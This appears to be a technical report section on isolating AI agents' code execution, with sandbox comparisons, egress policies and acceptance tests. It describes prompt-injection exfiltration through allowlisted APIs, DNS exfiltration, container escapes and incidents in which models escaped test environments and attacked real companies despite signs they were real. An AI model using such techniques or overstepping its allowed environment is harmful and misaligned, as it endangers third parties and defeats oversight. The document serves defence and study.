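gVisor puts a second kernel between the code and the host. This kernel, called the Sentry, runs as an ordinary program and is written in Go, a language that prevents many memory errors. gVisor intercepts each system call from the sandboxed code, and the Sentry handles it. If the code asks for its own process number, for example, the Sentry looks it up in a private table without involving the host's kernel.

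When a request needs the host, the Sentry makes the system calls itself, from a short permitted list, and a slightly more trusted helper process manages access to files. To escape, an attacker normally has to compromise the Sentry and then exploit a second flaw, in the host's kernel, through those few calls.

According to gVisor's *Performance Guide*, pure computation runs at full speed, while programs that make many system calls or open many files can slow down. An agent should therefore slow down little when it analyses a large table, but may take noticeably longer to install a package with thousands of small files. Programs that need a kernel feature the Sentry lacks will not work.

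### MicroVMs

A virtual machine (VM) has its own operating system, including a kernel. A hypervisor uses features of the processor to divide one physical machine into several VMs and separate them from the host. Code that takes over a VM's kernel still has to break through the hypervisor to reach the host.

A microVM leaves out most of the hardware-imitating software in an ordinary VM. *Firecracker*, a paper on the microVM software that AWS developed, notes that QEMU, the usual basis for such projects, has more than 1.4 million lines of code. An early LWN account put Firecracker at about 50,000. Less code gives an attacker fewer possible flaws to exploit, although Firecracker still relies on KVM, the part of the Linux kernel that runs virtual machines. Kata Containers runs each group of containers in a lightweight VM, which offers similar isolation to platforms that want to keep their container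 tools.

It is debatable whether VMs are safer than gVisor. gVisor's introduction calls VMs the gold standard of isolation, but its *Security Model* argues that the code that emulates a VM's devices can be more complex than a system call and just as exploitable. This criticism is fair for VMs with many devices but applies less to Firecracker, which AWS launched with only network and storage devices and a one-button keyboard.

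Neither design reliably stops side-channel attacks such as Spectre, in which code infers another program's data from the processor's behaviour. Hardware enclaves protect code from the host that runs it, so a platform that uses them still needs a sandbox to protect the host.

### WebAssembly

WebAssembly is a format for compiled programs that run inside another program, called a runtime. The code can use only the memory the runtime gives it. It can't make system calls and can only call functions that the runtime supplies, so a program given no file functions can't open a file.

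This works well for small, self-contained tools such as a date parser. It is less suitable for a coding agent, which relies on a shell, a package manager and thousands of existing Linux programs, most of which nobody has compiled for WebAssembly.

### Comparing the methods

The table combines figures from several sources. Wang and Zheng give approximate start-up times for bubblewrap, gVisor and Docker without administrator rights. gVisor's *The Sandbox Kernel for Agents* claims a start-up time of milliseconds. LWN's early figures for Firecracker are about 12 milliseconds to start its own process and another 125 to reach the first program in the guest. The Kata figure comes from Northflank, a hosting company.

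| Method | Between the code and the host | Start-up | Extra memory | Compatibility | What breaks it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating-system restrictions | Limits on system calls, files and visible processes | 6 ms (Sandlock) to 30 ms (bubblewrap) | Very little | Most programs; some need a blocked feature | A flaw in the host's kernel |
| Container | A private view of the host, on the same kernel | About 300 ms | Very little | Nearly all Linux software | A flaw in the host's kernel or the container runtime |
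| gVisor | A second kernel running as a program | Milliseconds (gVisor) or 200 ms (Wang and Zheng) | Small and mostly fixed | Most Linux software | A flaw in the Sentry combined with one in the host's kernel |
| Firecracker | A guest kernel and a hypervisor | About 140 ms | Under 5 MB, plus the guest's own memory | Linux software; no graphics processors at launch | A flaw in Firecracker or KVM |
| Kata Containers | A guest kernel and a hypervisor | 150–300 ms | Depends on the hypervisor, plus the guest's own memory | Full Linux | A flaw in the hypervisor |
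| WebAssembly | A runtime that controls memory and functions | Usually very short | Usually small | Only programs compiled for it | A flaw in the runtime, or a function that allows too much |

The start-up times come from different machines and measure different things, so small differences mean little. Loading software usually takes much longer anyway. In *Readie*, Sivaraman, Li and colleagues (2026) started a container from an image with three data-science packages that the host had not yet downloaded. The container was ready in 17.4 seconds, including 15.0 seconds to download and unpack the packages. A sandbox restored from a snapshot, a saved copy of its memory, with one of the packages already loaded was ready in 0.29–0.42 seconds.

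A platform that wants faster agents should therefore prepare its packages before it considers weaker isolation. It can't anticipate every package, because agents in 30.8% of the 6,833 sessions that Sivaraman and colleagues studied imported new ones after their first step. It also shouldn't load every package into one large snapshot, because each extra 100 megabytes added about 0.3 seconds to the restore time.

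The platform has to take snapshots before any customer's data enters the sandbox. Copies of one snapshot can also start with the same random-number state, so the platform should reset that state in each copy. Otherwise, two customers' programs might generate the same random key.

### Why language-level restrictions fail

Some tools run generated Python or JavaScript inside their own process and try to disable the dangerous parts of the language. A typical filter blocks imports and any function that opens files. But both languages let code inspect objects and follow the links between them, so a program can often start from something harmless, such as a piece of text, and reach a function the filter was meant to hide. Because an attacker needs only one such path, the filter's developers have to close them all, including any that a new version of the language opens.

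The maintainer of vm2, a popular JavaScript library for sandboxing code, discontinued it in 2023 after a series of escapes. Two sandbox escapes in the workflow tool n8n, disclosed in December 2025, let people with permission to edit workflows run commands on the server. One was in its handling of JavaScript expressions and the other in its Python sandbox. CVE-2026-40217, the LiteLLM flaw described earlier, was also an escape from a restricted Python environment.

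n8n's Python sandbox used a version of Python compiled to WebAssembly. WebAssembly does little good if the surrounding program leaves powerful functions within the code's reach.

An escape of this kind is especially damaging because the code already runs in a process that may hold the platform's keys and several customers' data. A language filter can catch honest mistakes early, but the platform needs to run the whole interpreter inside one of the stronger boundaries in the table.

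### The runc flaws of November 2025

runc is the runtime that Docker and many cloud services use to start containers. On 5 November 2025, Sarai (2025), in *runc container breakouts via procfs writes*, disclosed three flaws that could each let a malicious container take over its host.

Linux presents some kernel settings as files, and runc is supposed to stop containers from writing to the sensitive ones. The flaws let an attacker swap files or links while runc was setting up a container. runc then either gave the container write access to the wrong file or wrote to the wrong file itself. An attacker can use some of these settings to make the host run any program with full privileges.

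The attacker had to influence how the container started, for instance by supplying a malicious image or a malicious Dockerfile, the recipe for building an image. Sarai considered platforms that never ran untrusted images safe from these attacks, but coding agents often build images from the Dockerfiles in customers' repositories. On a shared host, one such build could have exposed every other customer's files.

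AppArmor and SELinux are common extra defences that restrict what a process may do, even if it runs as an administrator. They did not reliably help because the third flaw could bypass them, including when an attacker combined it with either of the others. User namespaces, which turn a container's administrator into an ordinary user on the host, mitigated the first two flaws. For the third, Sarai recommended rootless containers, in which runc itself has reduced privileges.

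Vendors had received the details on 16 October, and BeyondMachines reports that AWS released updates for its container services on the day of public disclosure. Platforms that managed their own hosts had to install runc 1.2.8, 1.3.3 or 1.4.0-rc.3 themselves. Two other runtimes, crun and youki, had similar flaws. The developers of LXC, another container system, consider containers without user namespaces fundamentally insecure and don't treat escapes from them as security flaws. That position is harsh but sensible for shared hosts. If each customer had a separate VM, the same escape would reach only that customer's guest system.

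### How current products isolate code

In the claude.ai chat service, Claude runs code in a gVisor container on Anthropic's servers, according to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*. The container's files last for one session. Running code on the servers protects the user's machine, but the agent can't work directly with the files on it.

Claude Code often runs on a developer's own machine. Its built-in sandbox uses Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux to limit where shell commands can write and what they can contact. Anthropic's documentation describes several gaps:

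- The sandbox is off until someone turns it on.
- It covers only shell commands. Local tool servers and hooks, which are scripts that run automatically at certain points, have the user's full access. The built-in file tools follow separate permission rules.
- If a required component is missing, Claude Code runs commands without the sandbox unless a setting tells it to exit.
- Claude may retry a failed command outside the sandbox. Depending on the settings, this can happen without a prompt.

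An organisation can turn on the sandbox for everyone and disable both fallbacks. For unattended work, Anthropic advises running the whole Claude Code process inside a container, a VM or its separate sandbox runtime.

OpenAI's Codex sandboxes local commands by default. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, it uses bubblewrap and seccomp on Linux, and Seatbelt on macOS. *Codex CLI Sandbox Internals* (2026) adds that Codex can fall back to Landlock if bubblewrap is unavailable. Commands can write to the project folder, but not to the Git directory or Codex settings inside it. In the cloud, Codex runs in containers that OpenAI manages. A setup phase installs the required software, and OpenAI removes any secrets used in that phase before the agent starts.

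Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, runs in the cloud by default. Anthropic creates a separate sandbox for each session and destroys it afterwards. On desktops that still run Cowork locally, code runs in a full VM that has access to the folder the user selected and Claude's own settings folder. Anthropic first ran the whole agent in the VM, but then the agent couldn't respond if the VM failed to start. Anthropic later moved the agent loop outside the VM and kept code execution inside.

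The VM also hides the agent's activity from a company's security monitoring software, which detects the VM only as a single process. Administrators can export event logs afterwards, but these don't replace live monitoring.

Anthropic reports that the hypervisor, seccomp and gVisor have been dependable across its products, and that the part that failed was a network proxy it wrote itself. Although this is one company's account of its own systems, it supports using well-tested isolation software and spending review time on the custom code around it.

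### Resource limits

Even without escaping its sandbox, code can slow down or crash everything on the host if it runs a loop that keeps starting processes or requesting memory. The platform should cap each sandbox's memory, processor time, disk space, number of processes and total running time.

gVisor relies on the host's control groups for these limits. Sandlock works without control groups and counts memory requests itself. Wang and Zheng consider this good enough for buggy code, but say control groups are stronger against code that deliberately tries to exhaust the machine.

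The caps also have to fit the host. If a host with 64 gigabytes of memory runs 50 sandboxes capped at 2 gigabytes each, the sandboxes can request 100 gigabytes in total. Most will use far less, so overbooking saves money, but one customer could deliberately start enough sandboxes to fill the host. A second cap on each customer's total use prevents this.

### Disposable environments and leftover state

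The platform should create a new sandbox for each session and destroy it at the end. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* warns that a sandbox that persists across users can carry contamination from one session into another. Creating a new sandbox for every command would add isolation, but an agent usually needs the files it made a minute earlier. If each container took 300 milliseconds to start, 30 commands would also take 9 seconds longer. Most platforms would do better with one strong sandbox per session and lighter restrictions on individual commands inside it.

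Some state has to survive, such as the code a customer asked the agent to write, and an attacker can hide commands in it that run later. Git hooks, shell start-up files and agents' settings files can all trigger commands automatically, possibly on a developer's machine with no sandbox. Anthropic's sandbox runtime blocks writes to many such files. On Linux, however, it builds its list of blocked files at launch, so the list doesn't cover files in a repository the agent downloads later. Anthropic advises users to review writable folders after unattended runs and, on Linux, anything else the session created.

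Opening a folder can be enough to run hidden code. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of flaws that let code run before the user had agreed to anything. In the simplest case, Claude Code read a repository's settings, including any hooks, before asking whether the user trusted the folder. Anthropic fixed the flaws by making Claude Code wait for the user's answer before processing those settings.

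When a harness copies results out of a sandbox, a symbolic link (a file that points to another file) inside an approved folder can lead it to a secret outside that folder. The harness therefore has to follow each link to its real destination before checking whether the path is allowed. Shared package caches can also carry one customer's changes to another, so the platform should make them read-only or keep a separate cache for each customer.

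### Choosing isolation by who shares the machine

When an agent runs on one developer's machine, the main risk is to that person's files and keys. Operating-system restrictions on the whole agent process are reasonable when the developer is watching and trusts the repository. If the agent runs unattended or the repository is unfamiliar, it should run in a container or VM with no personal credentials in it.

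MicroVMs for Macs still vary in usability. *SideKernel* (2026) reports that Docker Sandboxes and SideKernel itself each passed 19 of 23 tests of what users could do, while three other tools passed 12. SideKernel's developers ran the comparison, and some of the other tools were built for different uses.

A company that runs agents for its own staff on a server can start with containers. Each should run as an ordinary user, with user namespaces, read-only system files, a fixed image version and no privileges it doesn't need. If the agents read web pages or outside email, or the server holds anything valuable, the company should add gVisor or use VMs. Departments that must not see each other's data also need separate sandboxes, because a sandbox doesn't protect its data from the code running in it.

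A platform that runs many customers' code on shared hardware should give each customer's code its own kernel, through gVisor or a microVM, rather than rely on ordinary containers. No two customers should share a sandbox. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* similarly recommends isolated compute, such as VMs, and separate environments for users who must not share data.

The choice between gVisor and microVMs then depends mostly on the platform's hosts and workloads:

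- gVisor works on rented cloud VMs that can't run further VMs inside them, and it returns unused memory to the host.
- MicroVMs usually suit file-heavy work and software that needs unusual kernel features.
- gVisor can give code access to graphics processors, but it passes driver operations to the host's drivers, so a flaw in those drivers could weaken the boundary.

Customers with very sensitive data may need dedicated machines because of side-channel attacks. gVisor's developers note that code in one VM can exploit some processor flaws against another VM on the same physical core. At a minimum, the platform should avoid running two customers' code on one core at the same time.

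Small platforms may prefer to rent sandboxes from a specialist, which patches the kernels and hypervisors for them. The specialist can then usually read the customers' files and change the results that go back to the model, so the platform has to check the specialist's data terms and security as carefully as a model provider's.

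## Limiting network access, credentials and approvals

Code can leak data without escaping its sandbox. If it can read a customer's file and open an internet connection, it can send the file to anyone. A platform therefore has to limit which outside addresses the code can reach, as well as what it can read.

In February 2026, as part of an internal security exercise, a researcher at Anthropic emailed a colleague a prompt for Claude Code. The prompt looked like routine setup work, but one step asked Claude to read the colleague's AWS credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 repeats. A classifier would have had little to flag, because the instruction came from the user. Anthropic concluded that only limits on file and network access would have stopped the leak.

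### Building an egress policy

Egress control starts with blocking all outgoing connections over both IPv4 and IPv6. The firewall should run outside the sandbox, because code that gains administrator rights inside the sandbox could turn off a firewall running there.

Code may still be able to look up domain names when ordinary connections are blocked. Before a program contacts a website, it queries a DNS server for the site's numerical address, and that server may forward the query to a server run by the domain's owner. Code can therefore send stolen text to the domain's owner by hiding it in the name it looks up.

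AWS had this gap in Bedrock AgentCore, its service for running agents. AWS described the code interpreter's sandbox mode as "complete isolation with no external access". Palo Alto Networks' research team Unit 42 and the security company BeyondTrust (2026) found that code in the sandbox could still look up external domain names. BeyondTrust used these lookups to send commands into the sandbox and files out of it. BeyondTrust reported the flaw in September 2025. AWS deployed a fix in November, withdrew it, and decided in December to change the documentation instead. It closed the gap in April 2026, a month after BeyondTrust published its findings.

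Limiting the number of DNS lookups doesn't protect small secrets. Each of BeyondTrust's lookups carried up to 60 encoded characters, or 45 bytes, so a 40-character key fits in one, while a one-megabyte file would need about 22,000. The sandbox should therefore have no access to outside DNS.

The platform gives the sandbox a single way out, through a proxy that looks up permitted domain names, checks each request and forwards it. The proxy achieves little unless the platform blocks all other outbound traffic, because malicious code can otherwise connect directly. The proxy itself can also be attacked. In July 2026, OpenAI models under test escaped a sandbox through a previously unknown flaw in the package proxy, one of their few permitted routes to the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models (Willison, 2026). Operators should patch the proxy quickly and put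 a firewall around it, so that an intruder there can't reach the whole internet.

The proxy needs a short list of permitted hosts for each kind of task. Allowing a hosting company's entire domain is risky because an attacker can register a subdomain under it. The proxy should also check the IP address each permitted name resolves to, since someone who controls the name could point it at one of the platform's internal servers.

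Even a reputable host may accept data as well as supply it. Developers both publish and download packages on PyPI, and Willison describes OpenAI agents that exchanged thousands of messages by editing public wikis. A proxy can allow downloads and refuse uploads, but only if it decrypts the traffic, since encryption hides everything except the host's name. Pluto Security found a decrypting proxy in Anthropic's hosted agent service in April 2026. The drawbacks of such proxies are that they handle secrets in plain text and some programs reject their substitute certificates.

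The platform also has to block the cloud metadata service, an internal address where a cloud machine can get its settings and often temporary credentials. Rules for internet traffic may not cover this address. Unit 42 found that AgentCore's metadata service returned credentials in response to a simple request. In February 2026, AWS began requiring a session token for such requests from newly deployed agents. This helps against an outsider who can only trick an application into fetching an address, but code running in the sandbox can request a token.

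The proxy should log refused requests and alert staff to the suspicious ones. A refused request to an unlisted package site is probably accidental, but one to the metadata service deserves investigation. Theft through a permitted host won't trigger a refusal. Anthropic points out that once a poisoned tool result has steered an agent, the log contains only a successful, authorised call. The platform should therefore also record the destination, size and account of each allowed request.

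### Uploads through the model provider's own API

A list of permitted hosts is weakest when it includes a service where anyone can open an account. In October 2025, *Claude Pirate*, by Johann Rehberger of Embrace The Red, showed that Claude's code execution feature had this problem. The feature's default network setting allowed package sites and Anthropic's own API.

Rehberger hid instructions in a document and asked Claude to summarise it. Claude saved the user's latest chat to a file and uploaded it to Anthropic using an API key from the instructions. The key belonged to the attacker's account, so the file went there. The network filter allowed the upload because the destination was on its allowlist. One upload could carry 30 megabytes. Claude often refused the instructions, but Rehberger eventually found a version that worked.

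He reported the flaw on 25 October. Anthropic closed the report within an hour as a model safety issue outside the scope of its disclosure programme. On 30 October it said that such flaws were in scope and blamed the closure on a process error. Anthropic's documentation advised users to watch Claude and stop it if it accessed data unexpectedly.

The route was still open more than two months later, in January 2026, when PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* demonstrated the same attack on Claude Cowork two days after Anthropic released it. Hidden text in a document made Cowork upload a loan estimate to the attacker's account without asking for the user's approval. The demonstration used Claude Haiku, but in another test PromptArmor also got the more resistant Opus 4.5 to leak customer records. According to TechNadu's *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration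 via Prompt Injection*, Anthropic acknowledged the risk and promised an update to Cowork's virtual machine.

Anthropic's fix was to put a proxy inside the virtual machine. The proxy decrypts requests to Anthropic's API and passes only those with that machine's own session token, so it rejects an attacker's key even though the destination is correct. It also blocks request headers that would make Anthropic's servers fetch outside content. Rehberger had proposed the same principle of letting the sandbox communicate only with the logged-in user's account. derivai's *Inside Claude Tag for Slack*, an outside examination of another Anthropic product, also describes a proxy that decrypts and checks calls to Anthropic's API.

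Anthropic put the check inside Cowork's virtual machine because its servers can't distinguish Cowork's requests from those of other API customers. A platform that runs its own sandboxes can identify which sandbox sent each request, so it can put the check outside the sandbox, where code that takes over the sandbox can't change it.

Many platforms can avoid the problem by leaving the provider's API off the list, because the harness usually calls the model from outside the sandbox and the code inside doesn't need to. If that code does need access, the proxy should discard any key in the request, add the platform's own key and allow only the functions the task requires.

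Restricting uploads to the platform's account protects them from outsiders but may not protect them from other customers. If all customers share one provider account, an agent working for one customer might be able to open a file uploaded for another. The platform should block file uploads or give each customer a separate account or workspace.

The same attack could work through any permitted service with user accounts, including code hosts, cloud storage and chat tools. The rule for such a service should specify the repository, storage bucket or channel as well as the host.

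### Test environments with an open connection

A platform can also have a sound policy but fail to apply it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases, disclosed between July and September 2026, in which Claude models attacked real systems during security tests. Each model had to break into a fictional target and retrieve secret information. The prompts described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left access open. Irregular, an outside testing company, had built all the tests, and the models ran without Anthropic's usual cyber safeguards.

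| Model | What it did | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke its intended target by accident, then gained administrator access to an outsider's machine | It had tried eight times to end the task before the attack |
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | Attacked a company that shared the fictional target's name, and reached several hundred rows of its data | Its reasoning identified the company as real, but it continued |
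| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package on PyPI, which 15 real systems installed | It used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database |
| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | It concluded that the target was real and stopped |

The details of the Opus 4.6 case come from SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’*.

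In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributed the three cases then known mainly to operational failure, because the models appeared to believe that everything was simulated. The company withdrew that explanation in September, after its researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with stronger signs that the systems were real. The model kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now faults the models for biased reasoning about the evidence and recklessness in pursuing the task. The research model may have stopped by luck, since it continued the attack in most reruns.

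The models had been told to attack something, and Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. It also believes none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. The incidents are therefore better evidence about network isolation than about how a customer-service agent is likely to behave.

Three other companies confirmed similar cases in Irregular's tests. In a post that Willison quotes, OpenAI reported that a model had exploited a real website whose domain matched the fictional target's name. Gold reports in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* that Meta's Muse Spark exploited a vulnerability in another company's systems. Google confirmed that Gemini entered three companies' systems in May 2026, by guessing passwords in one case and using publicly posted credentials in the other two. TechRadar's *Google’s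 Gemini hacked three companies during Irregular AI ‘capture-the-flag’ testing* quotes a Google executive saying that the model stopped in all three cases. Google had known since July but considered disclosure unnecessary because it saw no harm to the companies.

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* attributes the problem to a single test scenario in which the fictional company's name matched a real domain. This can't explain all three cases that Anthropic disclosed in July, because each involved a different scenario.

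The incidents were also hard to find afterwards. Irregular puts the rate at fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. At that rate, a random sample of 1,000 transcripts would have less than a 10% chance of containing one. Anthropic's first review covered 141,006 runs but missed the January case because its search left out a set of transcripts. Anthropic also tried its new monitors on the three July cases. The monitors that review a model's reasoning after a run missed the Mythos 5 case because they accepted the model's claim that the environment was simulated. Monitors that block actions during a run reliably caught the behaviour.

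### Checking isolation from inside

Until they reviewed the logs, Anthropic and Irregular both believed the test environments were offline. A connection attempt from inside each environment would have revealed the mistake before the model started. An agent platform can test every new sandbox with a short script that tries to reach forbidden addresses, and refuse to start the agent if any attempt succeeds.

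Anthropic now asks testing partners to verify isolation before every evaluation (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). By default, partners may allow a connection only to the model's API, and they must keep the API keys outside the test environment. They should also have the model try to escape under close supervision, without internet access. A platform could run this escape test after major changes to its sandbox, since it takes too long to repeat for every session.

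The test script needs a server outside the sandbox that records what arrives. When BeyondTrust tried to contact its own server from AgentCore, the command appeared to fail, but the DNS lookup had already reached the server. A script that relied on the error message would have missed this. Each test should also look up a new random name, because a cached answer for an old name could keep the lookup from reaching the server.

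These checks needn't delay customers much. If ten blocked connections each take two seconds to time out, testing them one at a time takes 20 seconds, but testing them all at once takes about two. The platform can also test sandboxes before assigning them to customers. Long sessions need repeat checks because network settings can change during a session. The runs in Anthropic's incidents lasted 10 to 34 hours.

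Prompts can support these controls. Anthropic recommends phrasing limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of telling the model that it has no access. If a claim about the environment is false, the model may treat real systems as part of an exercise. The harness should also let an agent end a task it can't complete. The early Opus 4.6 tried to end such a task but failed.

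### Credentials inside the sandbox

A credential broker can keep tokens out of the sandbox, but it will still carry out any request a token permits. The platform therefore has to limit each token to particular data and operations.

BeyondTrust found that the default role in AWS's AgentCore starter toolkit could read every storage bucket in the account and had full access to its databases and stored secrets. Several AgentCore components could use this role, although they needed different permissions. A gateway may have to read stored secrets, for example, but a code interpreter doesn't. Each component should therefore have its own role.

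A bug-fixing agent's token might let it read one repository and write to one new branch, but not merge the branch or change the repository's settings. If planted instructions take over the agent, it can damage only that branch. Setting up these narrow permissions takes work, and some tasks will fail until someone adds a missing permission.

As with gateway keys, a short lifetime helps if someone finds a token later, but it does little against code that uses the token immediately. At 10 megabytes a second, code can copy 36 gigabytes in an hour, so a one-hour token with access to a whole database is still dangerous. For long tasks, the harness can renew tokens from outside the sandbox. Anthropic gives each Cowork virtual machine a restricted session token and can revoke that token without affecting the user's own credentials.

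Keys already on a developer's machine need protection too. Donenfeld and Vanunu (2026) showed in *Caught in the Hook* that settings in a malicious repository could make Claude Code leak the developer's Anthropic API key when the developer opened the project. Anthropic has since fixed the flaws.

### Which actions need a person's approval

Human approval makes most sense for actions that are hard to reverse and depend on the customer's intentions, such as paying someone, emailing an outsider, publishing code or deleting data that has no backup. A person should also approve any increase in the agent's permissions, including access to a new network host. Editing a file in a disposable workspace rarely needs approval, because the platform can restore the old version.

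Frequent requests make approval less useful. Anthropic found that Claude Code users approved about 93% of permission prompts, and reports that they paid less attention as they saw more of them. The approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, since most of the requests may have been harmless. Anthropic's sandbox, which lets Claude work within set file and network limits without asking, reduced the number of prompts by 84%.

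Approval also fails when the person has been deceived. In Anthropic's phishing exercise, the colleague chose to run the malicious prompt and might well have approved each step. Many office workers can't judge whether a shell command is safe, so Anthropic relies on fixed limits for Cowork.

An automatic classifier can handle some of the remaining decisions. Claude Code's auto mode blocks about 0.4% of harmless commands and misses about 17% of actions that go beyond what the user wanted. If errors are independent, about 11% of harmless 30-command tasks would have at least one command blocked. A 17% miss rate is too high for a payment system but may be acceptable in a sandbox where the agent can't reach anything valuable. Anthropic describes auto mode as one layer inside a sandbox, not a substitute for the sandbox.

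An agent with automatic approval can still make mistakes within its limits, such as rewriting the wrong files. The customer can undo that kind of mistake by restoring a saved copy of the workspace, but this won't reverse an email or a payment. Platforms should therefore approve reversible actions automatically and ask for approval for the rest. The router study found that many agents already run without human approval, so their safety depends on the limits placed on them.

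When the harness asks for approval, it should show the effect of the action, such as "Send payroll.xlsx to an address outside your company". It should build this message from the tool call itself, because a compromised agent could write a misleading summary. The approval should cover only those exact arguments, so that the agent has to ask again if it changes the recipient. To check whether reviewers are paying attention, a platform can occasionally show them a fake request that they should refuse and that does nothing if approved.

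### Acceptance tests

The tests below use accounts and servers that the platform owns. They include actions that should succeed, because a sandbox with a broken network would otherwise pass nearly every network test.

| Test from inside the sandbox | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Download a file from a permitted host through the proxy | The download succeeds, and the proxy logs it |
| Connect directly to the platform's outside test server, over IPv4 and IPv6 | Both attempts fail, and the server receives nothing |
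| Request an unlisted host through the proxy | The proxy refuses and logs the request |
| Look up a new random name under the platform's test domain | The lookup fails, and the domain's DNS server receives no query |
| Request settings and a session token from the cloud metadata service | Neither request gets a response |
| Request a permitted test name that points to an internal address | The proxy refuses to connect |
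| Upload a harmless file to the model provider with a second test account's key | The proxy refuses, and no file appears in that account |
| Publish a test package to a host permitted only for downloads | The proxy refuses |
| Connect to another customer's test sandbox | The connection fails |
| Use the session's token on another test customer's file | The service denies access |
| Use the same token after the session ends | The service rejects it |
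| Change the recipient of an email after someone has approved it | The harness asks for approval again |
| Make several forbidden requests in a row | The proxy logs them, and the staff on duty receive an alert |

The checks on connections, name lookups and the metadata service are quick enough to run whenever a sandbox starts. The platform should run the full set after any change to its network, proxy, credentials or provider features. A new upload function at a permitted host can open a leak even if the platform's settings haven't changed.

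An engineer's test of AgentCore's sandbox mode, published on haitmg.pl, found that outside websites were unreachable and their names didn't resolve, but the names of four AWS services did. The metadata service rejected a plain request but issued a session token when one was requested. The failed lookups are the desired result, but issuing the token would fail the metadata test in the table. If a platform can't block the metadata address on a managed service, it should limit the role behind it to the access the agent needs.
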